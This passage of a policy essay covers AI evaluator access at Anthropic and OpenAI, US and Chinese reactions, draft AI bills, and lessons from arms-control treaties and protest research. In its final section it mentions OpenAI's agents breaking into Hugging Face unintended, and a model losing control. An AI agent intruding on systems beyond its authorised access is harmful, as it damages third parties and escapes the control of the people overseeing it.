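The arrangement with METR is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without Anthropic's approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can redact a few categories of information fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White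 House adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. An important flaw in the comparison is that METR is there by invitation and lacks bank examiners' legal powers.

OpenAI has been slower. In October it was still finalising contracts with evaluators and promised details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. If their former colleagues believe them, people at OpenAI may be less willing to talk to evaluators.

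Both pledges still stood in early December, but in reduced form. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credited the companies with admitting evaluators but thought neither had provided the full access it promised, partly because each had intellectual property to protect. Even full access would not settle whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results often reveal little about a model's behaviour outside the test.

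The evaluator pledge is the clearest case of one company's promise changing what others promised. Altman called it a great idea and said "we will do the same", and 17 days after the essay the White House Accord asked all its signatories to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Some of the change at Anthropic might have happened anyway, because METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's November finding about the company's speed came from separate work that began before the pledge. Anthropic removed a lot from that report, but two weeks before the company's shares went on sale, METR was still able to publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, who was calling for slower progress.

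### What Washington and Beijing refused

OhmyNews reports that on 14 September Trump called everyone who wanted to slow AI down a hypocrite and singled out Amodei. The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that spreading fear and confrontation would only obstruct good global governance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

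The Chinese suspicion had some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety, but also to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it and preserve the American lead. China's government was unlikely to welcome a request to slow down from someone who also wanted it to stay behind.

Despite these refusals, a company could still admit evaluators or delay its own model. But Amodei's plan also called for developers in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress together, and he acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back products are generally suspect under competition law. His proposal for global coordination depended even more directly on the US and Chinese governments. By early December, the companies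 had started on the measures they could take alone, but no joint limit on the pace of development was known to exist, so each company that slowed down did so without assurance that its rivals would follow.

Two weeks after insulting Amodei, Trump presented an accord that contained a version of Amodei's evaluator proposal. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Pressure therefore seems to have produced some voluntary oversight and some diplomacy, but no commitment to slow development.

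Members of Congress drafted AI bills, but none became law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed one on 23 July that would require independent evaluation and incident reports from the largest developers. They had probably begun drafting it before the Hugging Face breach, because the bill followed so soon after. In September, senators from both parties, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, prepared a stronger bill that would let the government block unsafe models. More than 100 Democrats asked the House speaker to keep members in Washington to work on AI, but he sent them home to campaign.

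The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, opened an investigation of the leading developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure cannot have caused it.

### Does it take a crisis?

Four months before the breach, the British think tank Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which argues that better summits cannot produce a binding agreement while the main players want incompatible things. The United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty. China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to confidential model weights and training processes. The paper argues that a crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. Governments would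 have to decide quickly, and those that normally block agreements would find it harder to do so.

Their examples include the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety norms, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks. They also discuss Covid-19, where the global response was disjointed, and do not claim that crises reliably produce good rules. They think the outcome depends heavily on preparation, because governments in a crisis tend to use institutions and draft agreements that already exist.

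The summer's incidents prompted strong statements. The UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that the secretary-general used his farewell address to ask for "responsible pacing", and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards. A group of leaders issued the September Call. In the same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. By early December, the incidents were not known to have led to any new binding international duty or to the start of formal negotiations on one.

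Defenders of the theory would most likely say that the breach was too small to count as a crisis. Nobody was hurt and, as Amodei wrote, the economic damage was minimal, whereas the Chatham House scenarios include frozen financial markets and autonomous weapons that set off a war. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every incident that fails to produce a treaty is judged not serious enough, no incident can count against the theory. Its defenders would need to state in advance how much harm it takes to change a government's mind.

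The evidence fits the part of the theory about preparation better. The European Union already had a law, a supervisor and an enforcement date when the breach happened, and the Commission soon used them to demand details of the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments had nothing comparable ready at the global level. After Chernobyl, states took only five months to adopt a binding convention on early notice of nuclear accidents, but they did so through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed for nearly 30 years.

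## What earlier treaties and protest research show

Several weapons treaties, unlike any AI agreement, are old enough to show what a binding treaty does over decades. Public involvement varied widely across the four below, and the states that owned the weapons did not always join.

| Treaty | Who pressed for it | Who negotiated | Main duty | How others check | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
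| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Scientists, peace groups, non-aligned governments | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each state's own instruments | France, China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Governments alarmed by Iraq's gas attacks | About 40 states in Geneva | Destroy all chemical weapons and make no more | International inspectors | Egypt, Israel (signed only), North Korea, South Sudan |
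| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | A coalition of charities, the Red Cross, Canada and other mid-sized states | About 90 willing states in Oslo | Never use, make, stock or trade antipersonnel mines; clear the ground | National reports and campaigners' own research | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | A similar coalition, with Austria and Mexico prominent | More than 120 states in New York | Never make, hold, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear agency safeguards; no tested procedure for disarmament | All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies |

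### Two treaties that the main powers joined

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. Over the next few years researchers found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Arms-control campaigners can rarely point to a harm like this, which parents can picture in their own kitchens. The chemist Linus Pauling took a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists to the United Nations in 1958, and about 50,000 American women joined a one-day strike for peace in November 1961.

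The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban, but the Soviet Union ended the pause in September 1961. The same three governments settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, in Moscow in July 1963. It needed no inspectors because a test in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can detect from far away.

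The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did not slow the arms race. Its members moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came about with hardly any marches. Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and, in 1988, the Kurdish town of Halabja. The 1925 ban covered only the use of chemical weapons, so states could still make and store them. Diplomats and technical experts spent more than a decade on the new text. Their forum worked by consensus, the same rule that let Russia stall the talks on autonomous weapons in 2026. The rule was less of an obstacle here because Washington and Moscow both wanted a treaty and had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks.

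Chemical companies took part too, and some opened their plants for practice inspections. The finished treaty created an organisation in The Hague whose inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state can cover up equipment to protect its secrets, but it can't refuse the inspection outright. By July 2023, inspectors had supervised the destruction of all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared.

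Routine inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention works best on what a state declares. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use such weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on people. No member has publicly used its right to demand a short-notice inspection, so the most intrusive part of the treaty remains untested.

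### Two treaties that they refused

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 with six organisations. After a 1996 conference of the parties to the conventional weapons treaty agreed only on weak limits, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to leave that forum and sign a complete ban in Ottawa 14 months later. Governments negotiating the ban in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. The United States withdrew after the others refused its request for an exception for mines in Korea. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the ban.

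Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and the open trade in them has almost stopped. The United States stayed out of the treaty but hardly used antipersonnel mines for decades, as campaigners often point out. It last used them in quantity in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, so its restraint began before the treaty existed.

The mine ban has also proved easier to leave than its supporters hoped. The Global Observatory's *Weapons without Consequences* (2025) reports that Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia jointly announced in 2025 that they would leave it. Lithuania had just left the parallel treaty on cluster munitions, the first time any state had quit a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All four countries fear Russia, which never joined the mine ban and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. When a country fears a neighbour that hasn't joined a ban, it will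 stay in the ban only while an attack seems unlikely.

Campaigners against nuclear weapons copied the method of the campaign against landmines. According to Responsible Statecraft (2020), they replaced the usual arguments about state security with a humanitarian one, that any use of a nuclear weapon would destroy so much that no relief effort could cope. The resulting treaty includes help for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, and it entered into force in January 2021.

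No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has dismantled a warhead because of it. The treaty's defenders say it works by stigmatising the weapons, and point to banks and pension funds that have dropped companies involved in making them. That may matter in the long run, but landmines were easier to stigmatise because they were cheap and few generals thought they would decide a war. Nuclear-armed governments think their survival depends on their bombs. Judging by how Washington and Beijing talk about AI, they would probably also refuse to join a treaty on frontier models written without them.

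These four cases show that a campaign can produce a binding treaty without the main powers, but that such a treaty may do little about those powers' weapons. They also show that officials can write a demanding treaty with hardly any public campaign, at least when the governments with the weapons have already decided to give them up. Because the cases were hand-picked, they can't prove a general rule.

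### What a leader can get approved at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described a leader negotiating an international agreement as playing at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one table, and legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. An agreement has to satisfy both groups, so pressure at home affects a deal abroad.

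Putnam called the set of all agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". Approval can mean a formal vote, such as the US Senate's vote on a treaty, or the cooperation of anyone whose help the deal requires. If unions won't cooperate with an austerity plan that their government has promised to foreign lenders, the plan has in effect failed to win approval. Approval doesn't have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese armed forces had a special say over a naval treaty. China's leaders presumably have to satisfy ministries and an army, even though they don't face marches about AI.

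Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. But a small win-set can help a negotiator extract concessions, because they can honestly say "my Senate would never accept that." If both sides try this, there may be no deal that both can accept. A small win-set also makes promises less believable, since a leader may sign in good faith and then lose the vote at home. Putnam called this involuntary defection, and it worries negotiators as much as deliberate cheating.

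It is sometimes easier to reach an agreement with a divided country than with a united one. In Putnam's example, 45 percent of voters would accept only agreement A, 45 percent would accept only agreement B, and 10 percent would accept either, so either could pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent would accept only A, B could not pass. A government whose country has a firm position on AI may therefore have less room to bargain than one whose country is still debating the issue.

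Mobilisation can widen or narrow the win-set, the range of acceptable terms. People who expect to lose little without an agreement accept fewer terms, so a campaign that makes failure look frightening should widen the range. But making an issue political often brings in people who don't much mind if the talks fail, which narrows it. Putnam thought this happened with the Panama Canal treaties of the 1970s, and gives this effect as one reason diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919, touring the United States to rally voters behind the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate rejected it.

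Pressure from abroad can also help one side of a domestic policy dispute. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to lift controls on its oil prices. Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding but couldn't get it adopted alone. Each leader could then present the unpopular step as a condition of a larger agreement. Similarly, American officials who want mandatory testing might find a Chinese offer more useful than another domestic petition.

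### How much did protest matter to the test ban?

Negotiators originally aimed to ban all nuclear tests, including those underground. Seismographs couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Many people doubted that the Senate would accept a treaty with as few as seven. In Putnam's terms, the two countries' win-sets, meaning the agreements each could get approved at home, did not overlap.

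Leaving out underground tests ended that dispute, but the treaty still needed the Senate's approval. Early letters to Congress were overwhelmingly opposed, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, were wary. John F. Kennedy won the Chiefs' support by promising a vigorous programme of underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere. He also encouraged a citizens' committee, run largely by people from the peace movement, that campaigned for ratification. By September, polls found about four in five Americans in favour, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

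Trades like Kennedy's with the Joint Chiefs are common. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of presidents and arms control, argues that even leaders with a dovish reputation can overcome the limits on them by making deals with other elites. Kennedy's deal made the 1963 treaty shallower, because his promises to the military guaranteed that the development of new warheads would continue.

Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to this. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives the movement much of the credit, drawing on private records that show officials worrying about public opinion at home and abroad when they decided whether to test. Campaigners were also unusually close to the negotiations. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded the main American group against testing, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.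 He also urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech, which Kennedy did in June 1963.

Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) instead explains the treaty by great-power bargaining. Soviet leaders' main fear was a nuclear-armed West Germany. Joining a test ban would make it harder for West Germany to build its own bomb, so Trachtenberg sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement over Europe's future. Other historians put more weight on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and on Khrushchev's quarrel with China.

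The dates favour the second group on one point. The movement was most active between 1957 and 1962, and the treaty came only after the missile crisis. Protest also can't directly explain the Soviet decision, because Khrushchev faced no independent movement at home. Wittner better explains why the governments negotiated over testing at all. Generals had little reason to give it up, and the public was angry about fallout. The movement most likely made testing the subject of negotiation and made a deal safer for Kennedy, while the crisis and European politics determined the timing.

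The movement also lost much of its support because it succeeded. Once nuclear tests had moved underground, most people stopped worrying, although the arsenals kept growing. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes the next decade and a half. AI campaigners could likewise lose the support of people who oppose data centres, once developers have dealt with the neighbours' complaints.

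### Which treaties changed what states did

Case studies leave room for this kind of argument, so some researchers have turned to quantitative evidence. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered every quantitative evaluation of a treaty's effects that they could find. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies, according to the lead author's article for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 studies gave results in enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

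Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security), the researchers found no measurable effect in the intended direction. Some treaties may have done harm. Joining the UN's children's rights convention was associated with more child labour, while joining the main trade agreement was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

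Enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. The researchers counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues' argument that detecting a violation matters mainly because of the consequences that follow. The finding is discouraging for AI diplomacy, which has so far produced a good deal of transparency but no international penalties.

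Treaties written by small groups of states seemed to do better, and Poirier told Nautilus that the advantage was clearest below about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman think large forums may weaken a text until everyone can accept it, and this seems to have happened as the AI summits grew. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured soon after signing than when they waited for ratification or entry into force. The attention and contact that come with negotiating may cause some of the effect that lawyers credit to the law. If so, the Council of Europe's AI treaty has probably already had part of whatever effect it will have.

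The review excluded treaties between only two countries, so its results don't cover the large American and Soviet missile cuts. A finding of "no measurable effect" may mean that a treaty failed, or that few people have studied it well. Averages can also hide big differences between types of oversight, such as a committee that reads governments' reports and inspectors who watch the destruction of nerve gas. And states may accept penalties only in treaties they already mean to keep, in which case enforcement would be more a sign of commitment than a cause of compliance.

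*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* surveyed informed people in four rich countries four years after governments adopted the voluntary code. Most knew of no significant change in policy or regulation that resulted directly from it. The study draws on earlier work which held that social treaties need incentives that fit the participants' interests, institutions that can penalise departures, and advocacy groups with enough money to press for implementation. On that view, campaigners have work to do after an agreement is signed as well as before.

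### What the rain showed about the Tea Party

It is hard to measure what a protest achieves, because the biggest crowds usually gather where people already agreed with the protesters. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by using differences in rainfall between protest sites. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and federal spending, held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009. The date was the deadline for tax returns, so organisers couldn't move it to suit the weather, and fewer people turned up where it rained.

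The researchers compared places that had the same chance of rain in April but got different weather on the day of the rallies. Rain shouldn't otherwise affect local politics, so if the dry places later moved further to the right, their larger rallies are the likely cause.

They found that if an extra 0.1 percent of the population protested, or about 700 people in a typical congressional district, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 elections rose by 1.9 percentage points. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies voted more conservatively afterwards, and Democrats were more likely to retire where it had stayed dry on the day of the rallies. As a check, the team repeated the calculation with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and no date produced a cumulative effect as large.

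The effects did not fade. The researchers think the rallies mattered because strangers met there and later formed local groups, which raised money and persuaded their neighbours. The simplest explanation, that crowds just inform politicians of what voters already think, fits this less well, because politicians in rainy districts would have learned the same thing later by other means and the effects would have faded.

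This is the best evidence here that a peaceful protest can change votes in a democracy. It depends on the assumption that rain affected politics only through attendance. But a washed-out rally also gets worse television coverage, for example, though one could reasonably count that as an effect of the protest.

The result is less encouraging for AI campaigners than it looks. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined the 2009 Tea Party rallies, roughly 90 to 650 times the estimated turnout for the AI walkouts of October 2026. The largest known San Francisco march against AI drew at most about 0.05 percent of the city's population. The Tea Party also had a sympathetic party ready to turn its anger into votes, while many AI campaigners are trying to stay bipartisan. The study measured effects on elections and votes in Congress, and nobody has shown the same effect on a government's position in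 treaty talks.

### Why 3.5 percent is the wrong target

Campaigners of all kinds also cite an observation by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, that governments had almost always fallen when at least 3.5 percent of the population took part in a campaign's largest event. In the United States that would be nearly 12 million people.

The figure comes from a dataset that Chenoweth built with Maria Stephan, covering 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). The dataset includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that sought to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or win independence. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year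 of its peak. The American civil rights movement isn't included because it sought to change laws rather than overthrow the state.

That is why the number does not carry over to AI regulation. A regime falls when the people it depends on, such as soldiers, officials and business leaders, stop obeying. Huge crowds help because some of those people see friends and relatives among the protesters. To pass a safety law, legislators have to think that it is good policy or will win votes, but nobody has to desert the government. Persuading legislators may take far fewer protesters, or may fail even with far more. A treaty also needs the consent of foreign governments, whose soldiers and voters are not among the protesters. Commons Library, an online collection for activists, reports Chenoweth's warning that the findings may not apply to reform movements.

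Even for revolutions, the 3.5 percent figure is only a rule of thumb. Chenoweth (2024) notes in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that an uprising in Bahrain failed even though more than 6 percent of the population joined. Most nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 percent, although Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, wrongly says in a summary that most did. Harvard Magazine reports that the success rate of nonviolent movements has fallen from 65 percent in the 1990s to less than 34 percent since 2010, partly because governments have learned to keep their security forces loyal.

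The 1982 march for a nuclear freeze drew about 0.4 percent of Americans, roughly an eighth of the supposed threshold, so anything it achieved did not depend on reaching that threshold. An AI movement that aimed for 12 million marchers would be using a target from a different kind of politics, and might neglect organisation, strategy, staying power and other factors that Chenoweth thinks matter at least as much.

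### How far AI resembles the older cases

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that the success of past arms control depended on whether states wanted limits and whether limits were feasible. In deciding whether they wanted limits, states weighed a weapon's military value against how horrible people found it. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is out of reach but that narrower limits may be possible. Older treaties were also narrow. The nuclear test ban did not outlaw nuclear weapons, and the chemical weapons treaty still let the chemical industry make fertiliser.

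In some ways, AI is easier to regulate than these cases. Thousands of factories handle chemicals that could go into weapons, and dozens of countries once made landmines, but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and they depend on even fewer chipmakers. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concluded that with enough preparation, checking an agreement on large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have managed. This preparation would include ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system that governments could later extend quickly.

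Commercial interests are a much bigger obstacle to limiting AI than they were to limiting nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments were almost the only customers for nuclear warheads and nerve gas, so a ban cost private companies little. Chemical firms even had a reason to support the chemical weapons treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. A frontier model is its developer's main product, so a limit on training reduces what the company can sell. Negotiators might copy the chemical treaty's trade rules and let only members buy the best chips, which would give companies and governments a reason to favour joining. The good record of trade treaties suggests that such incentives are worth trying, but China would probably see this as another attempt to hold it back.

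AI also changes faster than any of these weapons. Mines are still recognisably the same weapon they were in 1997, but a limit on training computation becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The chemical treaty covers new inventions by prohibiting any toxic chemical, including those it doesn't list, unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and in quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty therefore already bans any new nerve agent developed for war.

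A rule based on purpose works less well for AI. It would cover someone who trains a model in order to build a bioweapon, but not a company that trains a model to do office work and loses control of it, which is the danger many campaigners fear most. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without the company intending it.

People also agreed on what the older treaties were meant to prevent. Doctors could count landmine victims, and laboratories could measure strontium from nuclear fallout in baby teeth. Governments have promised since the Seoul summit to define intolerable AI risk, but they still have no common threshold. Matthijs Maas, who compared military AI with nuclear weapons in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), is fairly hopeful that a small, organised community of experts can get arms control started, as scientists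 did in the nuclear case. But the scientists who campaigned against fallout were arguing about how much harm a known substance did, while AI researchers still disagree about whether the worst danger exists and have no comparable measurement to settle the question.
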